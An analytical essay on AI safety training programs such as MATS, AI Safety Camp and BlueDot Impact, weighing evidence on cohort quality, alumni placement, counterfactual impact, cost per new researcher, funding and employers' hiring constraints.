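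Someone who attended both an early cohort and the summer 2025 cohort gave a more moderate account. They guessed that quality had slipped slightly, and had met some fellows who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but said that most were very concerned about it. They said the earlier cohort had included both more impressive people and more "very incompetent" ones.

The ratings in the table support neither Kidd's claim that cohorts steadily improved nor Habryka's that they steadily declined. The average hardly changed across the three cohorts that had finished when they argued, and it rose somewhat in the next. But the figures start in summer 2024, so they leave out the early cohorts that Habryka admired. The falling acceptance rate is weak evidence for Kidd's claim, because it fell largely as a result of far more people applying. Picking one applicant in 20 rather than one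 in three improves a cohort only to the extent that MATS can tell which applicants are better. Rising coding scores are also weak evidence if they have so little to do with mentors' ratings.

Better records of the same kind would not settle the matter. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments tends to give high marks for everything. If fellows had become better engineers and less concerned about AI risk, their average rating could easily have stayed the same. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding test scores got somewhat lower marks for commitment, which hints at such a trade-off, but the evidence is weak because the sample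 is small and includes only successful applicants.

Kidd and Habryka disagree about what MATS should produce. Kidd wants to supply the researchers that mentors and employers are asking for. Habryka thinks that many good researchers don't know which problems matter most, and that a program which defers to them will train people to carry out the field's current plans without question. Kidd's fellows are what the field needs if those plans are broadly right, but more skilled people won't help much if the plans are wrong. Either way, an average across fellows would be a poor guide to MATS's impact if Rocket and colleagues were right that most of it comes from the most promising fellows.

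### AI Safety Camp's wider range of projects

AI Safety Camp began as the ten-day gathering on Gran Canaria and is now a part-time online program that runs from January to April. Participants work in small teams for about ten hours a week. The ninth edition, in early 2024, had 130 people on 26 projects, an average of five per team, and was twice the size of that winter's MATS cohort.

AI Safety Camp can take so many people because it doesn't depend on well-known mentors. Anyone with some research experience can apply to lead a project, and a year of a PhD or an earlier safety program is enough. Project leads write a plan, with help from the organizers if they need it, and then choose their own teams. They must put in at least ten hours a week. Linda Linsefors, one of the organizers, explained that leading a project is much easier than being a mentor. A project lead has to know what the team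 is trying to do and take part in the work, but doesn't have to oversee anyone's development as a researcher.

Linsefors agreed with a critic that the camp's participants were less accomplished on average than those at MATS. The camp deliberately set a lower bar, because MATS can't identify every promising person and many people can't leave a job or a family for three months in Berkeley. Some participants have gone on to MATS, which Linsefors took as evidence that the camp finds promising people before MATS can identify them. It could also mean that the camp made them better candidates.

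The organizers are just as open-minded about ideas. Linsefors accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it could reduce the risk from AI and no serious danger of doing harm. Her co-organizer, Remmelt Ellen, believes that no one can make AGI safe and ran a separate stream only for projects aimed at stopping AI progress. Most projects were in Linsefors's stream, but those at the ninth edition still ranged from interpretability to copyright litigation. A year later, one team at the tenth edition worked on expanding PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

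MATS's research is closer than AI Safety Camp's to what AI companies and the larger nonprofits already do. In winter 2024-25, 31% of its fellows worked on oversight and control, 23% on interpretability and 22% on evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. Another 13% worked on the theory of agents and how they interact, and 10% on governance. Both programs support interpretability and abstract theory, and both do some policy work. But none of MATS's seven current tracks is for campaigning against AI development, and its advisors would be unlikely to approve a proposal that most senior researchers think hopeless.

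MATS may miss a good idea because it is unfashionable, while AI Safety Camp may let newcomers spend three months on a bad one. Habryka, who once assessed the camp's project leads for a grantmaking fund, was unexcited by nearly all of their research directions. Linsefors replied that participants are adults who can read a project plan and decide for themselves. This is reasonable for people who know the field, but the camp is largely for people who don't, and who are least able to tell whether a plan rests on a mistake. AI Safety Camp intends to examine the assumptions behind projects more rigorously before accepting them for its twelfth edition.

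## What happens to participants, and whether the field can employ them

### Where participants are now

Most figures on participants' later careers come from the programs themselves. When MATS advertised its ninth program, it wrote that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field.

A 2024 survey gives some idea of how uncertain such figures are. MATS wrote to alumni of its first four programs, and 72 people, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment or control: 49% had a job or internship in the field, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to reply. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36% (0.46 × 0.78), if no one who didn't reply was doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well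 inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it down.

The 78% also suggests more job security than there is, because it includes independent researchers, many of whom live from one grant to the next. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to go back to. MATS found that among fellows who stayed on for the spring 2024 extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and a third were doing independent research.

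For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided depending on survey responses by going through 647 online profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS. He judged that about 80% worked in AI safety. When readers were surprised that the figure was so high, Clay replied that he had worked quickly, without a formal definition, and had been "eyeballing it a bit". His data also leave out anyone who didn't list a fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved on to other work may well be the most likely to omit it.

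Clay found that 72 people, or 11%, had gone on to a second fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. He thought this was inefficient. A reader replied that some people need six months to change careers and others need three, so a second fellowship may be the rest of their training. Some of the 72 may also have taken a second fellowship because they couldn't find a job, but the profiles don't show people's reasons.

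BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* has the most detailed figures for introductory courses. BlueDot's staff used applications, online profiles and a January 2024 survey to count how many of the 342 people admitted to the course were working on AI safety. The number had risen from 18 at the start of the course to 123, or 36% (BlueDot gives 37%). But 85 of the 105 newcomers had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. BlueDot thinks the course helped those 85 enter the field sooner, and that most of the other 20 would not be in it without the course. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers and £7,500 for each of the 20.

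BlueDot Impact now tells applicants that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". On the same page, it mentions more than 10,000 alumni and "a few thousand people" working to make AI go well. If the rate applied to all alumni, BlueDot would have placed about 2,500 people, which could be most of the field. It is more likely that the rate applies only to some courses or that "impactful roles" includes many jobs outside AI safety. Laura Thomas-Walters pointed out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, explain its method or give the number of graduates behind the percentage.

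### What they would have done anyway

Suppose Hanna finishes a fellowship and gets a job at a safety nonprofit, so she counts toward the program's placement rate. The fellowship has added a researcher to the field only if she would not have found such a job without it and the nonprofit would not have hired someone equally good in her place. Otherwise, it has at most helped her get a job sooner or made hiring easier for the nonprofit. Those benefits have some value, but a placement rate doesn't measure them or the number of researchers added.

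Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, looked at 17 training programs and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. The programs that discussed their counterfactual impact relied on asking participants. In the 2024 survey, for example, 78% of MATS respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, a figure that combines two different levels of confidence. The same survey found that 30% would have come without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argued that people this determined were the most likely to enter the field anyway. But they might still have struggled to find a mentor without the program, and alumni rated mentors and peers as its most valuable parts.

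Two programs can also claim the same success. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the program. AI Safety Camp lists two of Apollo's founders among its alumni. Both programs may have been necessary, but adding up their successes would count Apollo twice.

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed out. Because selection is so imprecise, the two groups should be nearly equal in ability. In a regression discontinuity design, an evaluator plots a later outcome, such as working full-time on AI safety after 18 months, against application scores. The size of any jump at the cut-off is an estimate of the program's effect. Programs already have the scores, and many of the outcomes are public, so they could do this for past cohorts without changing admissions. They would need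 applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data.

The main practical difficulty is that few applicants fall near any cut-off. Suppose 48 of 60 narrowly accepted applicants (80%) were working in the field after 18 months, compared with 39 of 60 who were narrowly rejected (65%). The margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 16 points either way, so the program might have had no effect. Thomas-Walters therefore recommended pooling data from several programs. The comparison is harder still for MATS, which has no single final cut-off because mentors rank applicants separately for each stream. If many of the people MATS rejects go to another fellowship, the comparison will show how much better MATS is than the alternatives, rather than how much good fellowships do overall.

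Some readers objected that the method compares the wrong people. An organizer at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said that its programs exist mostly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is a good answer if the aim is to get people into jobs, but a weaker one if a program helps an excellent researcher choose a better problem or meet a co-founder, because employment data wouldn't show those benefits.

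Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to speed up careers, and that its fellows would presumably go straight into a good job if they could get one. He opposed choosing fellows by lottery, which another reader had suggested, because mentors volunteer their time and insist on the best people. He also thought results would take too long if powerful AI is only a few years away. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. Such a study could even test whether MATS speeds up careers, by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first job.

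Kidd added that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. It may therefore know much more about that impact than outsiders do, though nobody else can check its methods.

### What AI Safety Camp pays for a new researcher

AI Safety Camp is the one program in the audit that commissioned an outside evaluation and published it in full. The evaluators, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research, estimated in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that 5 to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The formula is simple:

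Cost per new researcher = cost per participant ÷ share of participants who became researchers because of the camp

To estimate this share, the evaluators looked at 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting work from their camp project. Eight of the 21 (7.9% of the 101) had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields, and so had plausibly changed direction. The evaluators also surveyed alumni of all the camps, and four of the 24 who replied (17%) said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for no other alumni, the share falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%.

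They assumed that a camp for 100 people costs either $60,000 or $300,000. The table shows the formula's results for both budgets and each of these shares.

| Share who became researchers because of the camp | At $600 per participant | At $3,000 per participant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, assuming the worst) | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% (low estimate) | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% (publication records) | $7,600 | $38,000 |
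| 10% (high estimate) | $6,000 | $30,000 |

The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 pairs the cheaper camp with the lower share of participants becoming researchers, and the more expensive camp with the higher share. That would make sense if spending more on participants turned more of them into researchers, but the assessment contains no evidence that it does. Allowing every combination of the evaluators' inputs widens the range to $6,000 to $60,000.

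The costs may not match the camps in the study, either. The two figures seem to come from the camp's fundraising budgets at the time, which were $58,000 for a minimal program without stipends and $313,000 for a fuller one. But the larger budget was for about 160 people, or under $2,000 each. Both budgets were also plans for future camps, whereas the shares come from past camps, which had a different format. Neither budget includes the value of participants' own time.

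The share is even less certain. A single publication is a low bar for calling someone a researcher, and nobody knows how many of the eight would have entered the field another way. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out people who had published before but changed subject, and people who do useful work without publishing. Holton expected almost everyone to be heading for the field already and was surprised to find several clear exceptions. Lucius Bushnaq, now a researcher at Apollo, has written that without the camp there was a good chance of never entering the field.

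Critics also questioned the evaluators' independence. Both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp, and the assessment presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Holton investigated independently, but the organizers could comment on a draft. On LessWrong, one reader argued that evaluators rarely criticize the people who pay them, even when they mean to be neutral. Linsefors answered that the camp had asked for an honest assessment because it wanted to test its own beliefs. That may well be true, but readers cannot confirm it. The survey results also depend on what two dozen alumni remember about their own motives.

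Another critic thought the number of researchers was the wrong measure, since a few people do most of the valuable work. The critic also pointed out that only two of the eight papers on the camp's fundraising page were from 2022 or later. Neither had appeared at a top conference. Linsefors replied that the list covered only papers from camp projects, and that most of the benefit came from what people learned and did afterwards. That is a fair reply for a training program, but it means the camp's value depends on participants' later careers, which are the hardest outcome to attribute to the camp.

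Comparing the camp with MATS doesn't help much, because MATS fellows are further along and some have already been through the camp. At $40,800 per additional fellow, MATS would cost more than $30,000 per new researcher even if every fellow owed their career to it. The value of a new researcher also depends on how much time is left. At $30,000 each, $1 million pays for 33 researchers, or 333 years of work if each stays for ten years. One of the evaluators cut this to about 75 years by counting only half of the recruits and discounting later work by 20% a year. A three-year delay before they start would halve that figure.

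### How the camp has stayed open

The assessment came out while the camp was running out of money. The camp had received grants that originated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed in November 2022 it set aside $255,000 in case creditors demanded the money back. In June 2023 it froze a year's salary for three staff. One left, and Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers, warning there would be no tenth without new funding. Habryka, who was unimpressed by most of the camp's projects, had advised one grantmaking fund against supporting it. Ellen thought the camp was short of money partly because it was open to unusual ideas and its organizers had spent little time explaining themselves to funders.

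AI Safety Camp survived with help from private donors. In 2024 Ellen reported that the camp had raised enough to cover back pay and salaries for its tenth edition, which received 405 applications, 65% more than before. For the eleventh edition, the organizers told donors that $15,000 would let them support ten projects informally, $40,000 would fund a camp of 25 projects, and $300,000 would cover stipends across 40 projects.

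In 2026 the camp was still raising money one edition at a time. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* put the basic cost at up to $126,000 and asked for up to $180,000 so that the organizers could plan further ahead. According to AI Safety Camp's appeal, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match up to $110,000 in donations until the end of March. In a later appeal, the camp reported that $50,000 of the matching money was still unclaimed, which suggests that donors had given about $60,000. With the matching money, that would nearly pay for a basic camp.

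### Why trained people have trouble getting hired

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Many of their organizations had money and plenty of applicants but too few senior people to supervise new staff. The work suffers when a senior researcher supervises too many juniors, so organizations prefer people who need little supervision from the start. A few larger ones had room to grow, but internal headcount limits held them back.

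Employers rely on people they trust when a hiring mistake would do serious harm. Interviewees gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a researcher they knew, than to degrees, interviews or even publications. A fellowship is valuable to Hanna largely because her mentor can vouch for her. Someone without such a mentor is at a disadvantage, however good their work is.

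Some interviewees wanted longer fellowships, since three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others preferred four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but produce less research. Interviewees also asked for standard evaluations from mentors, with separate comments on qualities such as research taste and independence. The separate comments may help less than they hope, since the separate marks MATS mentors already give mostly reflect one overall impression.

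AI tools are making it even harder for juniors. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and someone then has to rewrite it. They expected demand for people who mainly carry out other people's technical plans to fall within two to five years. Organizations still wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an established agenda, but most technical organizations expected people who can create new research directions to become more valuable within two years.

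These are one interviewer's impressions, not a quantitative study, and MATS has an interest in the finding that fellowships are a useful way to hire. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman said nobody had formally checked. Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reaches much the same conclusion about junior and senior researchers, but it draws heavily on MATS's work. Thomas-Walters suggested more direct tests, such as measuring how long vacancies stay open and asking employers why a search failed.

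### Whom to train instead

If supervision is the main constraint, the obvious remedy is to recruit experienced researchers from outside the field. Żurek thinks new training programs would still be valuable if they aimed at more senior people. But people 15 years into a career have no equivalent of student groups, and if they have a mortgage to pay, they may not want a ten-week fellowship. Organizations such as Successif and High Impact Professionals offer them career advice, which is hard to provide on a large scale.

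Research managers could help the field's senior people get more done. Managers don't have to be outstanding researchers, so Żurek suggests that some people who plan to do research could achieve more by managing it. But the median mentor surveyed by Rocket and colleagues reported getting only 10% more done with a research manager's help, which would provide little of the supervision needed for thousands of new fellows.

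There is also a case for training more generalists, who run programs, hire staff and keep organizations working. A good head of operations may allow an organization to take on several more researchers. According to Żurek, generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, but hardly any meet the employer's expectations. Few candidates are both senior and committed to AI safety. Since most fellowships select for research skill, generalists have few ways to prove themselves. In 2026 Kairos and the research center Constellation set up the Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 generalists. Some people who hire in the field are less convinced that it needs outside managers, because they find it easier to teach a researcher to manage than to teach a manager to judge technical priorities.

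Kidd emphasizes founders, who can create jobs as well as fill them. Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. Nobody seems to know how many organizations start each year or survive, and Żurek guesses a few dozen at most. The field might have enough would-be founders but too little support for them. New organizations also need experienced staff, so unless founders can recruit from outside the field, they will compete for the senior researchers and operators that existing organizations can't find.

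### Do the programs supply the frontier labs?

The companies that build the most capable AI are also among the largest employers of safety researchers, so a training program might end up helping them build more powerful systems. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his data, or about 30, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. This estimate is as rough as his others, and it doesn't separate people who were improving AI capabilities from those who worked in, say, policy or security.

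In MATS's 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on capabilities. The report described three alumni doing such work, including two who had answered too late to be counted in the statistics. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and another combined pretraining with alignment there. The third was at a program for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. MATS had first listed five people but removed two who fell outside the survey period.

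More recent figures are hard to use. In the unsigned analysis of MATS data, all 18 respondents from one cohort in the 2025 alumni survey count as working at a "frontier lab", while 94% count as working at an AI safety organization. The categories must overlap, and "frontier lab" almost certainly doesn't have its usual meaning here. The analysis treats the survey as an upper bound on MATS's impact, because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

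AI Safety Camp's organizers take the strictest view of jobs at AI labs. They consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and have serious concerns about the other labs. But a program can't control where people go afterwards, and the alumni jobs listed in AI Safety Camp's appeal include positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a contract with Anthropic.

The main argument for working inside a lab is that some safety work can't be done anywhere else. A method that reduces harmful answers is of little use if it makes a model worse at coding or following instructions, and Teichman's interviewees said only people inside the labs can study these trade-offs in real products. Labs mostly give this work to engineers they already employ, so former fellows are more likely to get research jobs. One MATS alumnus who was about to join Anthropic planned to study models deliberately made misaligned, on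 Evan Hubinger's team. The alumnus hoped the results would inform safety policies at Anthropic and elsewhere, and also gave experience and savings as reasons for joining.

Even a job on a safety team may have mixed effects. Kidd noted that people in the field seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, has been good or bad for safety. It makes models better behaved, but also more useful and easier to sell. A job in pretraining doesn't prove that a program did harm either, since the person might have gone to a lab anyway. To judge MATS's effect, we would need to know how many people it drew away from capabilities work as well as how many it led there.
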